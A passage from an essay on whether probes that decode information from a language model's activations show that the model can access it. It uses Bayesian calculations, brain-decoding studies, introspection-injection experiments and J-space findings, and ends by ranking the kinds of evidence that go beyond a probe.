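Without premise 3, a probe's success can still support a conclusion about access by making it more probable. Suppose that a researcher initially gives a probability of 0.30 to the model's having access to C. Suppose also that the probe would succeed with probability 0.95 if the model had access and 0.60 if it did not. These figures are purely illustrative. By Bayes' rule, the probability of access after a success is

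(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.285 / 0.705 = 0.40,

and after a failure it is

(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.015 / 0.295 = 0.05.

The probe's success is only weak evidence that the model has access to the information, because the probe would probably have succeeded even without access. Since failure is eight times as likely without access as with it, a failed probe would be much stronger evidence that the model lacks access.

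Making the probe more sensitive to accessible content hardly helps. Even if it always succeeded when the model had access, a success would raise the probability of access only to 0.42. The chance of success without access, here 0.60, matters most. The table keeps the starting probability at 0.30 and varies the chances of success with and without access.

| Situation | Chance of success with access | Chance of success without access | Probability of access after success | After failure |
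|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| C is a word in the prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probe rarely detects unused information | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Coarse instrument, such as a brain scanner | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

In the second row, the probe can read C straight from the input, so its success is not evidence of access. To get closer to the third row, a researcher could use control tasks to rule out memorisation, use a simple probe, and choose a layer and a content for which the decoded information is unlikely to be only left over from earlier processing.

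The starting probability should also depend on the content. Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, to see how many of these features lie in the J-space. After excluding features that mainly trigger a specific next word, they found that at most about 15% lay in the J-space in any layer. The features outside it included the first digit of a page range in a citation and the loop variable in a piece of code. If 0.15 is a better starting probability for a feature chosen at random, a successful probe raises it only to 0.22. The starting probability should be higher for content that the model needs to answer the current question.

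Repeating the probe at other layers adds less evidence than it seems to. Two independent successes would raise 0.30 to 0.52, but successes at neighboring layers are not independent. Most of what is in the residual stream at one layer is still there at the next, so a probe that succeeds at layer 20 will almost certainly succeed at layer 21, whether or not the model has access.

The true value behind the 0.60 cannot be estimated from the brain studies. Their designers chose stimuli at the edge of visibility, so the share of hidden stimuli that a classifier can decode is not a base rate for information in general. The studies show only that the value is above zero. It may well be high for language models, because Fedzechkina and colleagues' probes could decode many irrelevant details of a picture. But some of those details may have been accessible, so that result does not determine the value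 either.

### How a scanned brain differs from a recorded model

A failed probe is more informative than a failed scan, because a scanner captures much less detail than a full record of a model's activations. But that extra detail also makes a successful probe weaker evidence of access than a successful scan. A scanner mostly picks up signals that many cells share, which are probably more likely than faint ones to influence the rest of the brain. A full recording also includes faint or obscure patterns that no later layer uses. In this respect, the brain studies may understate how often a probe finds information that the system has no access to.

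Probes may be better evidence of access than brain decoders are, because the signals they read are stronger and last longer. Haynes and Rees's classifier did only modestly better than chance with hidden gratings, while many probes are right more than 90% of the time. Dehaene and Naccache describe the activity that a subliminal stimulus evokes as a limited wave in specialised circuits that soon dies away, whereas the activations that probes read remain available to later tokens through attention. If the volunteers lacked access only because the signal was too weak or too brief, their result is little evidence about whether a model can access a strong and lasting signal.

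But a lasting signal may still reach only some of a model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a layer can retrieve from earlier tokens only what the layers before it computed. In a model with 40 layers, a property that first appears at layer 35 can reach only the last five layers at later tokens, however long the text goes on. People can also fail to use decodable information for reasons other than a weak signal. The volunteers who could not tell real faces from computer-generated ones saw both kinds clearly.

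Transformers also route information differently from brains. Information in visual cortex has to reach other regions before a person can talk about it, and it may never get there. In a transformer, every later layer receives the whole residual stream, and Gurnee and colleagues offer no evidence that the processing outside the J-space happens in isolated modules. Other things being equal, this makes access more likely in a model than in a brain.

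Because researchers can intervene precisely in a language model, relying on a probe alone is harder to justify, though this ability does not change how likely the model is to have access to the decoded information.

### What a model's own reports are worth

When a person denies seeing a stimulus, an experimenter can check the denial with a forced choice. The same check works well on a language model, because the researcher can read the scores of all the options instead of just the chosen one, and can ask 10,000 questions, which reduces the standard error to half a percentage point. A model's open-ended reports about what is going on inside it are harder to interpret.

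Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested such reports by adding the activation pattern for a known concept to several Claude models. He told the models that somebody might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. When the pattern came from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. The two best models, Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the layer and strength that worked best.

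The other 80% of trials resemble a volunteer's denials and again raise the problem of the criterion. Some older Claude models tended to refuse such exercises, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better. Macar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the open model Gemma-3-27B, in which adding a single learned vector improved reports of an injection by about 75% and left most of the underlying computation intact. A model can therefore say "no" because training has given it a cautious criterion, even if its activations contain plenty of information about the injected concept.

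A model's "yes" is no easier to interpret. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) repeated the injection test on open models and added trials that changed only the prompt, for example by stating that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Much like Claude, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B reported some of the real injections and seldom reported one on ordinary trials. But they also reported injections when only the prompt had been changed. Given "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, they could not reliably tell a changed prompt from an injection. They may have been detecting that something was unusual rather than inspecting their own activations.

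Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models, but Lindsey found that Claude could copy a sentence correctly while naming a concept he had injected at the same tokens. Claude may therefore be able to make some of the distinctions that the open models missed.

A model can also predict facts about its activations from the text alone. Singh and colleagues examined a method, introduced by other researchers, that labels each sentence according to the model's activations while processing it. The model is given some labelled examples and has to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did about as well using only the vectors for the input words, before the first layer had processed them, so success need not reflect self-knowledge. They also derived labels from a probe trained on shuffled data, so that the labels no longer corresponded to any evident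 meaning. The models' accuracy then fell to about what they would get by always giving the most common label.

A report can be right about its content even when it is wrong about its cause. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues injected nothing but started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. The most likely next word was "elephant", which had already been prominent in the J-lens readout while the model read the question.

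These results concern introspection, which access does not require. To have access to the fact that a sentence's subject is plural, a model has to be able to use and report that fact, but it doesn't have to report anything about its own activations. Ordinary reports have a related problem, because a model's prompt is still available when it answers, whereas Haynes and Rees's gratings were gone by the time the volunteers answered. If the model says that the subject is plural, it may have worked this out again from the words instead of using the representation that the probe found. A correct answer alone is therefore poor evidence that the probed representation was poised. The researcher has to change that representation, or move it to a prompt that doesn't contain the sentence, and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

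### Could later layers read it anyway?

A defender of premise 3 can reply that anything a probe finds in the residual stream is already poised, because every later layer receives the whole stream and could read whatever the probe can.

This reply depends on an ambiguity in "could". A later layer with suitable weights could read the information, but the model's actual layers may not have those weights. In the earlier example of two cells, the tilt was lost in the same way, because the only reader added the cells' responses instead of subtracting them. If a merely possible reader were enough, the information about hidden faces in the volunteers' brains would have been poised too.

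Even if the model's actual layers can recover the information, that may take further processing. Someone who has just read "17 × 24" can work out that the product is 408. The figures determine the answer, and she knows how to multiply, but she cannot use 408 as a premise until she has calculated it. If being able to recover information were enough for access, she would have access to everything she could calculate, and a model would have access to all its conclusions about a prompt before the first layer had run, because the prompt and the weights already determine them.

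The answers that Chen and colleagues' probes could read early were also recoverable, since the model often went on to give them, but not yet ready for direct use.

A harder case is information that a model brings into its J-space when a question requires it. Claude could report the tense of a passage, for instance, although "past" was absent from the readout when it only had to continue the text. But Gurnee and colleagues put the question before the passage, so the model could prepare the label as it read. The experiment shows that Claude can make tense reportable when the question comes first, but not that the tense it encodes without a prior question is ready to report. Asking after the passage would be a better test. Later tokens cannot change what a transformer has already computed at earlier ones, so the model would have to rely on what it had stored while reading.

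Sometimes the extra processing is so slight that insisting on it seems pedantic. When Claude read a long list of unrelated words, the readout at any comma contained only about six of the words it had read so far. Claude could presumably still repeat one of the missing words, since attention can retrieve it from its position in the list. In 2006, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues named a similar category in people, calling information *preconscious* if it is strong enough to enter the workspace but stays outside because attention is elsewhere.

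Much of what probes find may be closer to preconscious information than to information about a masked grating. The reply can establish no more than this, and even this requires evidence, for each piece of information, that the model would retrieve it when a task called for it. Readiness for use is a matter of degree, as Block allows that access is in general. Researchers need to measure how much processing separates the information from its use, and a probe does not measure that.

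### What would count as an unseen stimulus for a model

In a close counterpart to the experiment with faces and houses, a probe could read a feature of the model's input, but the model's forced-choice answers about that feature would stay at chance over thousands of trials and several wordings of the question. The scores the model gives the options would also have to contain no information about the feature. The visual tasks on which Fu and colleagues' models scored near chance come closest, but part of that failure may be due to how the models choose an option.

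Researchers can make a picture harder to see by dimming it or showing it for only 17 milliseconds. They have no easy way to do the same with text, because a language model receives every token at full strength unless they alter the vector that represents it.

Gurnee and colleagues did something similar by blending two words. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries, A and B:

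(1 − α) e_B + α e_A.

At α = 0 the input is purely B, at α = 1 it is purely A, and in between it is ambiguous. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer they measured how far the activation h had moved from the one that pure B produces, h_B, towards the one that pure A produces, h_A. This can be written as

share = (h − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|².

If h_B is (0, 0), h_A is (4, 0) and h is (1, 2), the share is 4/16, or 0.25, so the activation is a quarter of the way from B to A.

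In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with α. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the J-space starts to have meaningful content, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them. For the most ambiguous mixture of each pair, most shares were near 0.5 in early layers. By about halfway through the network, the J-space part of the activation had settled on one country or the other in most sentences. The rest of the activation often settled only a few layers later.

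The losing country may be an unseen stimulus. Early activations reflect how much of it was in the mixture, so a probe on them could presumably detect it, but later layers seem to treat the input as the other country. To test whether the losing country is unseen, researchers would have to ask the model to choose between it and a third country that was not in the mixture, and check whether the model does better than chance.

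Global workspace theory predicts a sudden switch of this kind, called ignition, when a stimulus enters the workspace. The experiment suggests ignition but does not establish it. Sharp boundaries also appeared outside the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that found them in the middle layers of language models without invoking a workspace. The two-way split came from comparing different sentences, some of which may have suited one country better, whereas in a person the same stimulus at the threshold of visibility can produce either outcome on different occasions. The mixture also always contained two countries, so the experiment tested how the model resolves an ambiguity rather than how it detects something faint.

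Dehaene and Naccache proposed a detection test in which a researcher shows a multimodal model the same image at many levels of contrast. If the theory applies, activity in the layers before the workspace should rise steadily with contrast, while the J-space representation should switch on at a threshold. At exactly that threshold, the representation should appear in some runs and not in others. The runs would need some random variation, such as a little noise in the image, because a model given identical inputs performs essentially the same computation every time. Just below the threshold, a probe might read an object that the model could not name or pick from a list. This would match the brain studies more closely than anything yet tried with text.

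They also proposed a test that leaves the stimulus at full strength but occupies the workspace with another task. People concentrating on one thing can fail to notice another in plain view, such as a person in a gorilla suit. If the J-space has a similar limit, a demanding task should keep other decodable content out of the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues later had Claude copy a sentence while concentrating on two other things. Two unrelated concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, interfered little with each other. When one appeared in the readout, the other also appeared 46% of the time, compared with 53% in a control. When Claude had to think about a concept and solve 3² − 2, the two appeared at the same token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control. The answer to the calculation was among the readout's top five words at some point in the response on 72% of trials,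 down from 95% when the calculation was the only extra task. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as a sign of limited capacity, though they say it is unclear whether the limits resemble those of people. The concept and the calculation mostly appeared at different points in the response, so the experiment does not show that either became inaccessible.

### Evidence that goes beyond a probe

Stronger evidence of access has to come from how the model uses the information. The kinds of evidence below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

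1. *Selective decoding.* The probe succeeds on the real labels and fails on suitable control labels, and it predicts C rather than something that usually accompanies C. This establishes that the information is present.
2. *A change in behaviour.* Altering the representation changes an output in the expected direction, and random changes of the same size do not. The model can then use the information in at least one way. Singh and colleagues warn that such a result shows only that the representation has a causal role, not that the model can introspect on it.
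3. *Use without the original text.* The model's later layers give the right answer when the researcher moves the representation to a prompt from which nobody could infer C. This excludes the possibility that the model is just rereading the words.
4. *Use across different tasks.* One change alters the model's reports, its inferences and its choices of action, including in tasks for which it had no special training, and each result fits the new content. Swapping one country for another in Claude's J-space came close to this, but most of the outputs were short answers.
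5. *Flexible control.* The model keeps C available over a delay, uses it to override a habitual response, and brings it up without a list of options. These abilities disappear when the researcher blocks the representation and survive a matched change elsewhere.

The last kind of evidence is still scarce. Claude needed an early J-space representation to avoid naming a country that a text implied. In another test, which followed a suggestion by Dehaene and Naccache, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Removing J-space content made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. Those results are preliminary.

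The earlier probabilities show how much the fourth kind of evidence could add. Suppose that a swap would change the answers to several dissimilar questions with probability 0.70 if the model had access to C and 0.05 if it did not, and that this result is independent of the probe's once we know whether the model has access. A successful swap would then raise the probability of access from 0.40 to 0.90. A failed swap would lower it only to 0.17, because the researcher may have swapped the wrong direction or chosen the wrong layer.
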